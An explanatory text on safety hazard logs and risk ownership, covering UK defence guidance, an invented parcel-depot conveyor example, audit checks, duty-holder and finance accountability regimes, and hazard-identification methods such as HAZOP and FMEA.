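The Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, a page in its online toolkit, gives three examples of a status: newly opened, awaiting confirmation that the controls are in place, and ALARP. One status field may not be enough, as H73 shows. Its two labels, "Open" and "Unclassified", described different things. If both are recorded in the same field, an unassessed hazard can look like one that is only waiting for a spare part.

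Under the Ministry's procedure, only the log's administrator should be able to add, edit or close an entry. All appropriate project staff, auditors and regulators can read the log. Restricting edits stops a manager with a deadline from quietly changing a hazard's status. However, the administrator can type "ALARP" into the status field but has no authority to decide that the risk is ALARP, and the software will record the administrator's name on every change, whoever decided on it. Each change therefore needs a written request that names the person who made the decision.

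A hazard stays open, and the argument that it is ALARP stays provisional, until someone confirms that all the agreed actions are complete. The Ministry gives the example of a control that depends on an operating procedure, which may not be written until long after the hazard is identified. Closing the hazard before then would mean relying on a document that does not exist. No one should use the equipment, even in trials, until an accountable person has formally declared its risks ALARP. In exceptional military circumstances, the Ministry allows that declaration while controls are outstanding, under strict guidelines. A log should make such entries easy to find.

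The evidence needed depends on the control. For a new part, it would be a test of the part as built and fitted. For training, it would be an attendance list that someone has checked against the list of people who do the job. For a procedure, it would be a record of someone watching the work, because a signed procedure shows only that somebody wrote it. The Ministry's standard also requires contractors to do engineering work capable of finding "counter-evidence", signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. An entry should also hold those results.

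Nobody should delete a hazard from the log, because a later reader couldn't tell whether the team had considered it and ruled it out or never thought of it. If a hazard no longer matters, the administrator closes it and marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the reason. *The Hazard Log*, a textbook chapter, recommends recording even hazards that seem incredible, because one of the worst things anyone can say after an accident is that they had not thought it could happen. It also recommends keeping tolerable hazards as a historical record. The label "not credible" needs particular care because it stops all further work on a hazard based on one judgement, so it should carry the name of whoever made that judgement.

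The team should update the log, including the entries for closed hazards, after a relevant incident, a change to the design or its surroundings, or new information about a hazard. MIL-STD-882E has a similar rule for equipment in service. According to AcqNotes, a website on American defence procurement, relevant changes include new users, missions and software, and the people who manage the risks must have a way of hearing about them. Whoever approves a change to the system therefore has to check which closed hazards it affects.

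### The journal and the audit trail

The journal records the history of the log. In SMP11 it contains the date the log began, the entries made, and references to the safety plan, analysis reports and committee minutes. Readers can use it to find the papers behind a decision if the minutes are good, but the journal doesn't necessarily show who changed a score or what the score was before.

Other parts of the Ministry's guidance set a higher standard. Because the log could end up as evidence in legal proceedings, its records should be "accurate, attributable, up to date and complete". Contractors must also record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind each estimate of risk so that others can review and reconstruct it. For each decision, this means that an audit trail should contain:

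- the date, the person who decided and the capacity in which they did so;
- the old value and the new one;
- the evidence they had, including anything that pointed the other way;
- the assumptions and arithmetic behind any score;
- the options they rejected, and why.

Rejected options are the easiest to leave out of the hazard record, but they are among the most useful later because the ALARP test is about measures the organisation decided not to take.

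NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, calls for a log that shows each hazard's progress from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. Timestamps make it harder to backdate an entry, but a reason that nobody wrote down will still be missing. The clinical safety officer has to approve each version of the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers specifications for exchanging health data, to signify that the safety information is accurate and appropriate. Approving the whole log is a useful check on the record, but it does not make the officer the person who accepted each risk.

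### Transferring a hazard, or the whole log

Sometimes a team finds a hazard that belongs to another project. For example, engineers working on a truck may discover that its radio interferes with another project's equipment. Under SMP11, they pass the information to the person with delegated authority for that area and record the transfer in their own log. The procedure does not require a reply, so the log could list the transfer as complete when nobody has read the message, and neither project would be working on the hazard. It is safer to keep the original entry open until the recipient has accepted the hazard in writing and supplied a reference number from the other project's log.

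Naming an owner for each hazard is harder in health IT, because a standard or a program may go to hundreds of hospitals. The Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB) wrote a standard for referral information, and its *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* describes how it handled the risks. The PRSB reduced some through the standard and transferred others, with guidance, to the "implementers". It stressed that the guidance on certain hazards needed to become a requirement for implementation. Otherwise, those risks would pass to a whole class of organisations, none of which had agreed to take them on. DCB0160 helps because it requires each hospital to do its own assessment, although someone there still has to read the guidance and open an entry in the hazard log.

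A handover is clearer when the recipient is named. The NHS Standards Directory describes a plan for the Core Information Standard in which the clinical safety officer would hand the safety case to the PRSB's clinical director, as its owner. Ownership of the case and its residual risks would then pass to NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT.

Responsibility for the log can also pass from one organisation to another. In defence, the main contractor may run the log during development, and the Ministry's team may take over when the equipment enters service. Whoever takes over the log should count the open and unassessed entries on the day of the handover and sign for that number.

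### A conveyor belt, from identification to closure

The following entry is invented. A parcel depot has a conveyor, Belt 4, that jams about 300 times a year. Fitters stop the belt at a panel and clear the jam by hand, but someone in the control room can restart it while they work. The depot scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. Severity 4 means one death or permanent disability. Likelihood 3 means about once in ten years, 2 about once in a hundred and 1 about once in a thousand.

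Entry PD-017 records the hazard "Belt 4 restarts while a person is clearing a jam" and links it to the accident "arm drawn into rollers". The existing controls are the stop button and a warning sign.

| Date in 2025 | Decision or event | Person responsible | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A workshop identifies the hazard. As a stopgap, fitters must shut down the whole line before clearing a jam | Ruth Tindall, maintenance manager, becomes hazard owner | None yet | Open, unassessed |
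| 17 March | Tindall assesses the risk from three years of jam records | Tindall | 4 × 3 = 12 | Open, assessed |
| 7 April | The team agrees two controls: a power switch beside the belt that fitters can padlock, due 30 June, and training in its use, due 31 July | Gareth Pugh, supplier's engineer, owns the switch; Moira Keane, training manager, owns the training | Target: 4 × 1 = 4 | Controls agreed |
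| 12 May | Tindall moves to another depot. She and her successor sign a handover note | Alan Frew becomes hazard owner | 12 | Controls agreed |
| 24 June | Pugh fits the switch. With the padlock on, the belt will not start from the panel or the control room, or after a power cut | Pugh | 12 | Awaiting evidence |
| 31 July | Only 38 of 44 fitters have done the training | Keane | 12 | Awaiting evidence, training overdue |
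| 22 August | The last six fitters do the training | Keane | 12 | Awaiting evidence |
| 3 October | Frew's supervisors have watched 30 jams. The fitter used the padlock in 29 | Frew | 4 × 2 = 8 | Awaiting acceptance |
| 13 October | The operations director accepts the residual risk and the administrator closes the entry | Stuart Lomas, operations director | 8 | Closed, review in October 2026 |

Tindall based the score of 12 on an estimated 0.1 injuries a year. The belt had restarted twice in three years while someone was clearing a jam, and she assumed that a fitter's hands are among the rollers for about 15% of the job, which gives 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1. She did not lower the score for the stopgap rule because she had no evidence that fitters were following it. Anyone who doubts the 15% can substitute another figure and see whether the score changes.

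When Frew took over as owner in May, he compared the training list with the rotas and found that the list omitted six agency fitters who worked nights. He added them, which is why the July figure was 38 out of 44. If the handover had only changed the name in the log from "Tindall" to "Frew", Keane could have reported full attendance in July and the entry would have looked ready to close. Tindall's name stays in the log with her dates because the March assessment was hers.

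The final score was also worse than the target. If fitters fail to lock the belt in one jam out of 30, the expected rate falls from one injury in ten years to one in 300. But 30 jams is a small sample, and the true share of unlocked jams could plausibly be as high as 15%. That would mean an injury about every 70 years, so Frew chose likelihood 2. If the log had only an "after controls" column, filled in when the team agreed the controls in April, it would still show a score of 4.

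Lomas could also have replaced the junction where parcels jam, which the supplier had offered to do in April for £1.5 million. In October he recorded that he had seen the result of the 30 observations, and that £1.5 million was grossly disproportionate to preventing perhaps one serious injury in a hundred years. He also recorded that any unexpected restart, a new motor or control system, or a change of agency would reopen the entry. A different director might have asked for another month of observations before deciding, and the record would allow an auditor to criticise Lomas for not doing so.

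### Checks that expose a failing log

An outsider who knows little about the system can learn a lot about a hazard log in an afternoon. Most of the checks below need only a spreadsheet and a current staff list.

| What to check | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of hazards open, month by month | The share is not falling as release approaches, so the team may not finish in time |
| Share of hazards with no risk score | Nobody knows the total risk, whatever the summary of the safety case claims |
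| Age of each open hazard, and time since its last change | Long silences suggest an owner in name only |
| Controls with no owner, or whose owner has left | Nobody is doing or maintaining the work |
| Controls past their due date but counted in the residual score | The score describes a system that does not yet exist |
| Closed hazards with no evidence, or evidence that does not match the control | Someone closed the paperwork and not the hazard |
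| Scores that fell without a new control or new data | Someone may have changed the number to meet a threshold |
| Transfers with no acceptance from the recipient | The hazard may belong to nobody |

The share of hazards still open is the easiest figure to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. A high share is healthy early in a project, when people are still finding hazards. Late in a project it should stop a handover, as it should have for the Nimrod, where 40% of hazards were Open and 30% Unclassified. But a low share can be worse than a high one. Once the project team had rated all the outstanding Nimrod hazards, the figure would have improved greatly even though the duct had not changed. The share also doesn't measure severity, so if ten hazards out of a hundred are open, a reviewer should ask whether those ten include the ones that could kill somebody.

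For that reason the most valuable check is to read the evidence behind a random sample of closed entries. The reviewer opens each document, checks that it concerns the right control and the current version of the system, and asks the control owner whether the control is still working. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if a reviewer examines 20 closures from a big log and finds no faults, up to about one closure in seven could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. With 60 clean closures the figure drops to about one in twenty. A sensible approach is to read every closure for the most severe hazards and sample the rest.

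The dates in a log can also point to problems. If half the closures fall in the week before a safety review, the team may have been catching up on its filing, or it may have been under pressure to produce a good figure. Comparing two snapshots of the log, taken six months apart, will show whether the same hazards reappear with new due dates. When they do, the owner usually lacks the money or authority to get the work done, so asking them to try harder is unlikely to help.

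## Choosing the person and giving them authority to act

Alan Frew, the hazard owner in the conveyor example, had the authority to correct a training list but not to spend £1.5 million on a new junction. If the depot had also made him the risk acceptor, he would have been accepting a danger that only his director could pay to remove.

### Tests of a real owner

An owner needs the power to stop the activity, or at least direct access to somebody who has it. In British military flying, officers called aviation duty holders have answered for risk to life since the reforms that followed the Nimrod Review. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, they should halt routine flying if they find a risk to life that they cannot show to be ALARP and tolerable. Owners also need to be able to use their power in practice. A plant manager may have the authority to shut down a line but know that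 she would lose her job if she did it twice. An auditor can ask when the owner last stopped anything and how the owner's superiors reacted.

Money is harder to secure, because hardly anyone has enough. Duty holders have to ask for theirs in the annual budget round. If they object to a budget decision and lose, a named person of at least two-star rank (such as a major general or air vice-marshal) should be responsible for overruling them. That person still cannot oblige the duty holder to accept the risk, so a duty holder who cannot get money for a modification can ground the aircraft. This gives the people who control the budget a reason to listen.

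The owner also has to understand the hazard. The Military Aviation Authority endorses duty holders below the service chiefs only on written evidence that they are qualified, and it treats experience of supervising flying as essential. Under ASEMS, the safety case should also contain evidence that the people in key roles were competent for them. Frank Walsh, the Nimrod safety manager whom Haddon-Cave thought out of his depth, would probably have failed such a check.

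Competent people still make bad decisions if they hear about problems too late. RA 1020 entitles duty holders to "full and timely visibility" of any budget measure that could harm air safety, and entitles the lower two levels to direct access to their superiors. The duty holder who owns the safety case should chair a meeting at least once a year to check whether its argument still holds. The equivalents for a hazard owner in a company are incident reports, test results and a place at the meeting that approves changes.

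Finally, the person must accept the job in writing. A useful letter of appointment states which hazards or activities it covers, what the person may stop or spend, whom they answer to and when the appointment starts. The signature matters partly because somebody who has to sign the letter will read it first. If a candidate refuses because there is no budget, the organisation learns that it has not funded the role.

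Advisers can make up for some gaps in a candidate's knowledge, and every duty holder has a chief air engineer and other specialists for that purpose. If the candidate lacks authority, advisers cannot supply it, so the organisation has to grant it or name someone more senior.

### Naming a person, naming a post, and handing over

Under RA 1020, the heads of the armed services are senior duty holders because of their position, and they appoint the duty holders below them by name.

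A named person is more likely to have left than a post is to be vacant. If the log names a post, such as "the operations director", responsibility passes automatically to each new holder. But the new holder may never have heard of the hazard, and a reorganisation can abolish the post without anyone checking the log. Naming a person lets the organisation test their competence and get their consent, but the entry becomes wrong the day they leave. It is best to record the post, its holder's name, the dates they held it and a deputy. After an accident, an investigator needs to know who held the post at the relevant time and what that person had read.

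There should also be a rule for covering absences. British banks and insurers can cover a senior manager's unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without a regulator's approval, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises these firms' financial soundness. The regulators revised this rule, among others, in April 2026.

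The most demanding handover rule is in Issue 9 of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210*, on the ownership of risk to life. Incoming duty holders should review every existing hazard that presents a credible risk to life, until they are personally content that each risk is ALARP and tolerable. A successor who is not content has to reduce the risk, refer it upwards or stop the activity. For the review to work, the handover needs to contain:

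- every open risk, with its score and the date of the latest evidence;
- controls that are late or temporary, and any limits on use that depend on them;
- requests for money that somebody refused and objections that somebody overruled, with names;
- the powers and budget that the successor will have;
- the moment at which responsibility passes, and both signatures.

Refused requests are the easiest item to leave out, because they may embarrass people who are still in post. But a successor needs them more than any other item to judge whether a control is late because of bad luck or because nobody will pay for it.

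When equipment passes from the organisation that buys it to the one that uses it, each can think the other is in charge. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy (JSP 376)* (2024) generally makes the head of the programme accountable until the equipment enters service, and the user accountable afterwards. If it is unclear which of them is accountable, they must agree on one.

### Four regimes compared

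The regimes in the table all attach somebody to a danger in advance, but they choose that somebody in very different ways.

| Regime | Who is named | For what | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| British military aviation | Service chiefs by post, and officers below them by name | Risk to life from the aircraft in their area | Personal legal accountability, which a court may test after an accident |
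| MIL-STD-882E, American defence | An official whose rank depends on the size of the risk | Accepting a risk before people or equipment face it | The standard sets no penalty |
| Building Safety Act 2022, England | Whoever owns or must repair the common parts, often a company | Spread of fire and structural failure in occupied high-rise homes | Compliance notices, fines and up to two years in prison |
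| Senior Managers and Certification Regime, British finance | An individual for each senior function | The activities in that person's statement of responsibilities | A fine, a ban or lost pay |

**British military aviation** has three levels of duty holder. The senior duty holder is the head of a service, the operating duty holder is a two-star officer, and the delivery duty holder is usually the commander of an air station. RA 1210 calls them risk owners, although they do more than accept risk. They can delegate the management of a risk but remain accountable for the risk.

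How senior the owner must be depends on the risk's rating, which comes from a grid of severity and likelihood. The service chief owns Very High risks, the two-star officer owns High and Medium risks, and the station commander owns Low risks. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill three or more defence staff engaged in the activity, or one member of the public. A catastrophic risk is rated Very High if it is likely to happen at least once a year, High if at least once in ten years, and Medium if less often, so a station commander can never own one. These details come from Issue 9 of the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210*, and readers applying them should check Issue 10 (2026), published in June 2026.

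The duty holders' chain runs parallel to the ordinary chain of command, and officers in the chain of command must not try to influence duty holders' safety decisions. In war, however, an operational commander may order flying beyond the limits set in the safety case. If the duty holder will not extend those limits, the commander accepts the risk and must record and justify the decision. The Military Aviation Authority considers 72 hours the longest reasonable period for such flying in all but the most exceptional cases. Requiring the commander to accept the risk is valuable because responsibility moves at a known moment to a known person, and the duty holder doesn't remain answerable for someone else's decision.

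MIL-STD-882E, the American standard, sorts risks into High, Serious, Medium and Low, and Department of Defense policy sets the rank needed to accept each. The executive in charge of buying for the whole service accepts High risks, the officer in charge of a group of programmes accepts Serious risks, and the manager of the individual programme accepts Medium and Low risks. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, so officials who will never fly in an aircraft cannot accept such a risk alone on behalf of the people who fly in it.

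The Nimrod's hazard H73 shows how a regime's rules determine who can accept a risk. The project team graded it catastrophic but "improbable", which is Medium on both the British and the American grids, if the word means roughly the same on each. Under MIL-STD-882E a programme manager could accept it, and George Baber's job was close to that. Under RA 1210 a two-star officer from the operating side would have to accept it, so the decision would have left the project team even with the team's mistaken estimate of likelihood. It is unclear whether that officer would have asked better questions.

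Tying risk acceptance to rank gives people a reason to score a risk just below the threshold for a more senior officer, or to split one hazard into several smaller ones. Suppose a station commander owns ten separate hazards, each rated Low on the British grid and likely to kill one crew member about once in 20 years. Together they would kill someone about every two years. A single hazard with that rate would be Medium, and the two-star officer would own it. RA 1210 therefore tells duty holders to understand their overall exposure as well as each risk. It also warns that a risk's position on the grid doesn't show whether the risk is ALARP or tolerable.

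The **Building Safety Act**, which Parliament passed after the Grenfell Tower fire, covers the management of occupied residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Without anyone appointing them, the "accountable person" is whoever holds the legal estate in the common parts, such as stairs and corridors, or has a duty to repair them. The Ministry of Defence uses the term differently. If there are several accountable persons, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person and must prepare the safety case report. Every accountable person must assess the risks in their part of the building and take all reasonable steps to control them.

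This method gives every building an accountable person, because every building has an owner, and it puts the duty on someone with legal control of the building. But the owner gets the duty without any check of competence or consent, and the accountable person may be a company run by residents who volunteered as directors and can only raise money from their neighbours. The original bill would have required a building safety manager for each building, but the government dropped that post, largely because of its cost to leaseholders. Directors can still be personally guilty of a company's offence if they consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. In practice, a company still has to name someone inside it to look after a hazard.

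**The finance regime.** In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". The regime that followed applied to banks from March 2016, all insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019. The PRA runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

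Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm combines these statements in a map. Certain responsibilities, such as the firm's approach to outsourcing, must belong to a senior manager. This makes it possible to search for gaps, which is difficult with only job titles. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their roles.

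A senior manager is liable only if the regulator shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. When judging this last point, the PRA may consider the size and complexity of the firm and how well the manager arranged and monitored any delegation. Parliament first intended to make managers prove their own innocence, but abandoned the idea before the regime began.

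The failure of a new computer system at the British bank TSB resembles the Nimrod handover. When the bank moved its customers to the system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its main IT supplier adequately, and that the bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

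### Whether naming changes behaviour

The finance regime has the most evidence, mainly from the PRA's evaluation. Between 2019 and 2020 the PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers, surveyed its own supervisors, held interviews and examined regulatory data. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, as did 96% of the units that run the regime inside firms. About 70% of supervisors found it had helped them hold individuals to account.

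The 94% comes from regulated people who were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules and judging an industry that includes themselves. The PRA acknowledged the first problem and advised "a degree of caution". The small sample is a minor weakness by comparison. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that it covered less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions, but if the 117 managers had been chosen at random, the 94% would be accurate to about four percentage points either way.

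An independent survey by the Banking Standards Board found a smaller improvement. The share of employees at its member firms who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees had less reason than their managers to overstate the regime's benefits. But the survey measured opinions, the group of firms was changing, and there was no comparison group outside the regime. Banks were also under many other pressures to behave better.

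Records of what firms and regulators actually did are less encouraging, or at least harder to interpret:

- In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of 16 cases of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. With roughly 7,850 senior functions, that is about one case a year for every 2,200 functions.
- From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut the variable pay of someone responsible. The rules on pay are older than the regime, however, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added anything.
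- In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers. Firms withdrew 98, and the PRA had never formally rejected one.
- Since January 2016 the PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals, but most of the concluded cases concerned breaches of older standards.

The FCA's record was similar. Through a freedom of information request, the consultancy Bovill found 34 FCA investigations from March 2016 to September 2020 (MoneyAge, *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*, 2020). Eleven had closed without action and one had led to a fine. Bovill compared this with the almost 50,000 firms in the regime, but about 48,000 of them had been in it for only nine months. In the best-known early case, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He was fined for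 his own conduct, so the case is weak evidence on whether statements of responsibilities work.

The small number of cases could mean that managers behave well, that firms don't report misconduct, or that the regulators find the charges hard to prove. The withdrawn applications are just as ambiguous, since a firm may withdraw a weak candidate to avoid a refusal. None of these figures shows that banks fail less often or harm fewer customers because a document names the person responsible. The PRA could not compare Britain with other countries either, because too few had several years' experience of a similar regime.

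The more convincing evidence is about how supervisors work. After meeting a firm, the PRA increasingly writes to ask it to name the senior manager responsible for each major risk. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, described this as asking which manager is "on the hook". The answer gives the regulator someone to contact the following month, though it doesn't prove that the risk falls.

The reforms of 2025 and 2026 reduce the paperwork but keep the principle. When the government consulted on changes in July 2025, HM Treasury repeated the Chancellor's view that the regime had improved standards but imposed costs and friction. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says the government intends to remove the certification rules from statute and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. It also intends to repeal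 the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities, which would let the regulators write their own rules on those statements. The government aims to halve the regime's burden.

Most of the changes that needed no new law took effect on 24 April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms*, 2026). The rules the FCA eased include those on statements of responsibilities, responsibilities maps and regulatory references (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026). The rest of the reform depends on Parliament, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included a bill for it (Forvis Mazars, *PS26/6*, 2026).

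The Treasury says that several statutory requirements do not further improve conduct. It bases this on a decade of experience and on responses from the industry, so the evidence for cutting the regime has much the same weakness as the earlier favourable survey. Some of the 58 respondents warned that too few senior functions could leave gaps or overload the remaining managers. Delay in approving managers looks like a weaker reason for reform, because the FCA reported that it already decided 94.7% of applications within two months, and the PRA 98%.

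The other regimes have even less evidence behind them, but the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes a problem in the duty-holder system. The teams that buy equipment had often led the practical work on safety cases, and the Authority's audits found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use them. Naming an operator as owner had evidently not been enough to move the work to the operators.

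### Scapegoats and the "moral crumple zone"

Naming somebody in advance can make it easier to blame one person and change nothing else. This risk is more serious in British defence because, under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, individual officers and civil servants can be prosecuted but the Ministry, as part of the Crown, cannot. A duty holder also cannot know in advance whether a decision will be judged acceptable, since RA 1210 says that only a court can definitively decide, after an accident or incident, whether an ALARP argument was valid.

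Defenders of named responsibility have two good replies to the objection that it creates scapegoats. First, the "reasonable steps" test is based on what the manager did, so a manager who asked the right questions and acted on the answers has a defence even if the outcome was terrible. Second, when a duty holder's objection is overruled, the rules require a record of who overruled it. An organisation that records only the owner's name, and not the names of those who refused funding, leaves the owner to take the blame for their decision.

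Haddon-Cave recommended a "just culture", which lies between blaming people for everything and blaming them for nothing. It holds people to account for what they did or failed to do, while ensuring that the organisation learns from the accident. This is hard to apply because the same interview may have to serve both purposes. There have been few cases in finance, which suggests that naming people has not led to many punishments there, although it may also mean that the threat is weak.

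Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, raised a related objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that operators of automated systems absorb the blame and so protect the technology, like the "liability sink" that Ryan and colleagues describe. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Discussion afterwards focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them so poorly prepared.

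The operators Elish describes had usually not been named as the owner of any hazard, and were blamed because they were there. Naming a more senior person before an accident can therefore protect operators, provided that person chose the system or could have withdrawn it. If an organisation names the operator as hazard owner, it creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone in advance, by formally making the operator answerable for a system they had little control over.

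Even senior people may lack control. In June 2015 the Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 15/26* (2015) amended RA 1020 on the grounds that duty holders had "no authority over the standards" of airworthiness and maintenance work. The amendment made them accountable mainly for safe operation. Within weeks *NAA 15/31* (2015) restored the old text because the change had gone through without proper consultation, which did not answer the argument about authority. RA 1020 now makes duty holders accountable for continuing airworthiness and maintenance as well, but limits their role to oversight where an accredited military maintenance organisation does the work. It also makes a separate official personally accountable for the soundness of the design. This division matches responsibility to actual control more closely, but it creates more boundaries to manage.

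Civil aviation divides responsibility further. The manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make their own safety argument, and no single owner answers for the whole. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Where conditions vary, as they do in military flying, somebody has to consider all the parts together.

### Defensive paperwork

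People who may have to defend a decision in court tend to write for the court. RA 1210 comes close to requiring this, since it says that risk owners will assess how their ALARP decision would be judged after an accident. That could make owners think harder, but it could also lead to long documents that the people doing the work won't read, which was one of Haddon-Cave's complaints about military safety cases. He quoted the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, who thought that people felt less personally responsible as the number of rules grew.

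Finance provides some support for the objection. Firms with many certified staff told the Treasury that they carried out thousands of individual assessments a year with little benefit, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on a reference. Some interviewees feared that firms would choose "safe" candidates who resembled the last holder of the post, but the PRA had no data to confirm or reject this.

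Most of these complaints concern the yearly certification of people well below senior management. They are a good reason to name few people and choose them carefully, but a much weaker argument against a two-page statement of what the finance director is accountable for. A short record also protects an honest owner better. If Stuart Lomas had to explain why he kept Belt 4 running, one page with the 30 observations, the price of the new junction and his reasons would help him more than a folder of meeting slides.

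Owners can also protect themselves by sending every decision upwards. To prevent this, RA 1210 keeps each risk at the lowest level with enough authority and resources, and requires senior duty holders to report back on the risks they receive. An organisation can check for this problem by counting referrals. If a director receives 40 a month, the managers below either lack the authority they need or are afraid to use it, and the director is probably not reading them all.

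## Handling hazards that nobody has considered

A hazard with no entry in the hazard log has no owner and no controls, and nobody has decided that its risk is acceptable. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022) points out that people can take no specific action against a hazard they have not identified. But an organisation can decide in advance who must look for missing hazards and who must act when someone finds one.

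### Four ways a hazard goes missing

Suppose that, in the year after the parcel depot closed its entry for Belt 4, four more dangers come to light:

- A jam crushes a parcel containing a lithium battery, which catches fire. Nobody at the workshop had thought of batteries.
- The belt runs backwards and drags in a fitter's sleeve. Somebody had suggested this, but the team dismissed it as not credible because the belt has no reverse button.
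- The rollers injure a night cleaner. The team had studied only sorting and jam clearance, so cleaning was out of scope.
- A packer catches her hand in the gap between Belt 4 and another firm's sorting machine. Each supplier had assumed that the other would guard the gap.

All four accidents might be reported to the director as "unforeseen", but only the battery fire surprised the whole team. In the other three, somebody made a decision or an assumption, and the depot could have named the person responsible for it.

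| Why the hazard was missing | Who can be responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | The owner of the search, then the default owner | Search well enough, then act on the first report |
| The team thought it not credible | Whoever made that judgement | Give a reason, and say what evidence would overturn it |
| It was out of scope | Whoever set the scope | Find someone to cover the excluded part and get their written agreement |
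| Each party thought another had covered it | Whoever is in charge of the whole system | List the boundaries between parties and get one of them to accept each |

A hazard that nobody on the team thought of may still have been well known elsewhere. If other depots had already had battery fires, the owner of the search should explain why nobody rang them. If there had never been one at any depot, there may be nobody to blame.

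Scope is easier to judge. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) tells teams to look beyond steady operation to installation, maintenance, upgrades, emergencies and disposal. If a team following it had left out cleaning, someone would have noticed.

The gap between the machines resembles the Nimrod handover, where the customer and its adviser each relied on somebody else's work. One named party needs to state in writing who is responsible for such a gap, because two parties can each deny responsibility without knowing that the other has done the same.

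### A default owner, and an owner for the search

The default owner holds every hazard that is not in the log. This person must have the power to stop the system, so at the depot it would be Stuart Lomas, the operations director. Owners should understand their hazards, but nobody can understand a hazard that nobody has described, so the default owner's job has to be narrow. Lomas receives reports of new dangers, decides the same day whether the belt can keep running, and makes sure that each danger is entered in the log. He owns each one until somebody suitable accepts it in writing. He should answer for ignoring a report or making reports hard to send, but not for failing to predict the battery fire.

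Managers who want to avoid responsibility for a hazard may describe it vaguely and leave it with the director, who is the default owner. The depot should therefore set a deadline for finding a permanent owner and count the hazards that miss it.

Somebody else should own the claim that the search was adequate. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that nearly every safety case depends on this claim. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method of building and checking safety arguments. If developers argue that a system is safe because each hazard is under control, they also need what the paper calls a side-claim, which is that they have identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. They might support it with evidence that they applied a well-accepted method diligently, or leave it as an open assumption.

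Even a diligent team can miss hazards, so no honest engineer could sign a statement that the team had found them all. She could sign one that lists the uses and conditions the team examined, the methods it used, the people it consulted and the parts it left out. The Ministry of Defence already requires a project to record most of this and to justify its techniques in the safety case. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, want AI risk registers to record the scope, assumptions and methods of the search, with dated versions. None of this helps much if the signatory's bonus depends on the release date, so the owner of the search should come from outside the delivery team.

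### HAZOP, failure modes analysis and STPA

The Ministry of Defence thinks no single technique is likely to be enough. It recommends working in groups, because few people know about every kind of hazard and one person's remark may prompt another's. It also supplies checklists, with headings from lasers to rodent damage, but warns that they work badly when used by people with only a vague idea of the system. A team should not rely on a checklist alone, except for standard installations whose hazards are already well studied.

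In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each part of a process and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what it is meant to do. At the depot, the team would apply "reverse" to the direction of the belt and ask how that could happen. An electrician might answer that swapping two of the motor's three supply wires during a repair would make the belt run backwards. The team would then see that the lack of a reverse button is not a good reason to dismiss the hazard. Because a HAZOP is a search for departures from the intended process, it tends to miss dangers that exist when everything runs as intended, such as a battery travelling at normal speed. The team also examines one section at a time and can overlook how sections interact.

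In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists each component, each way it could fail and what would follow. For the lockable switch beside Belt 4, one failure is that the electrical contacts weld together, so the belt still has power when the padlock is on. The remedy might be to make fitters press "start" before they reach in, to check that nothing moves. FMEA usually covers one failure at a time, so it is weak at finding combinations of failures. It is also little help with accidents in which no part fails, like the cleaner's.

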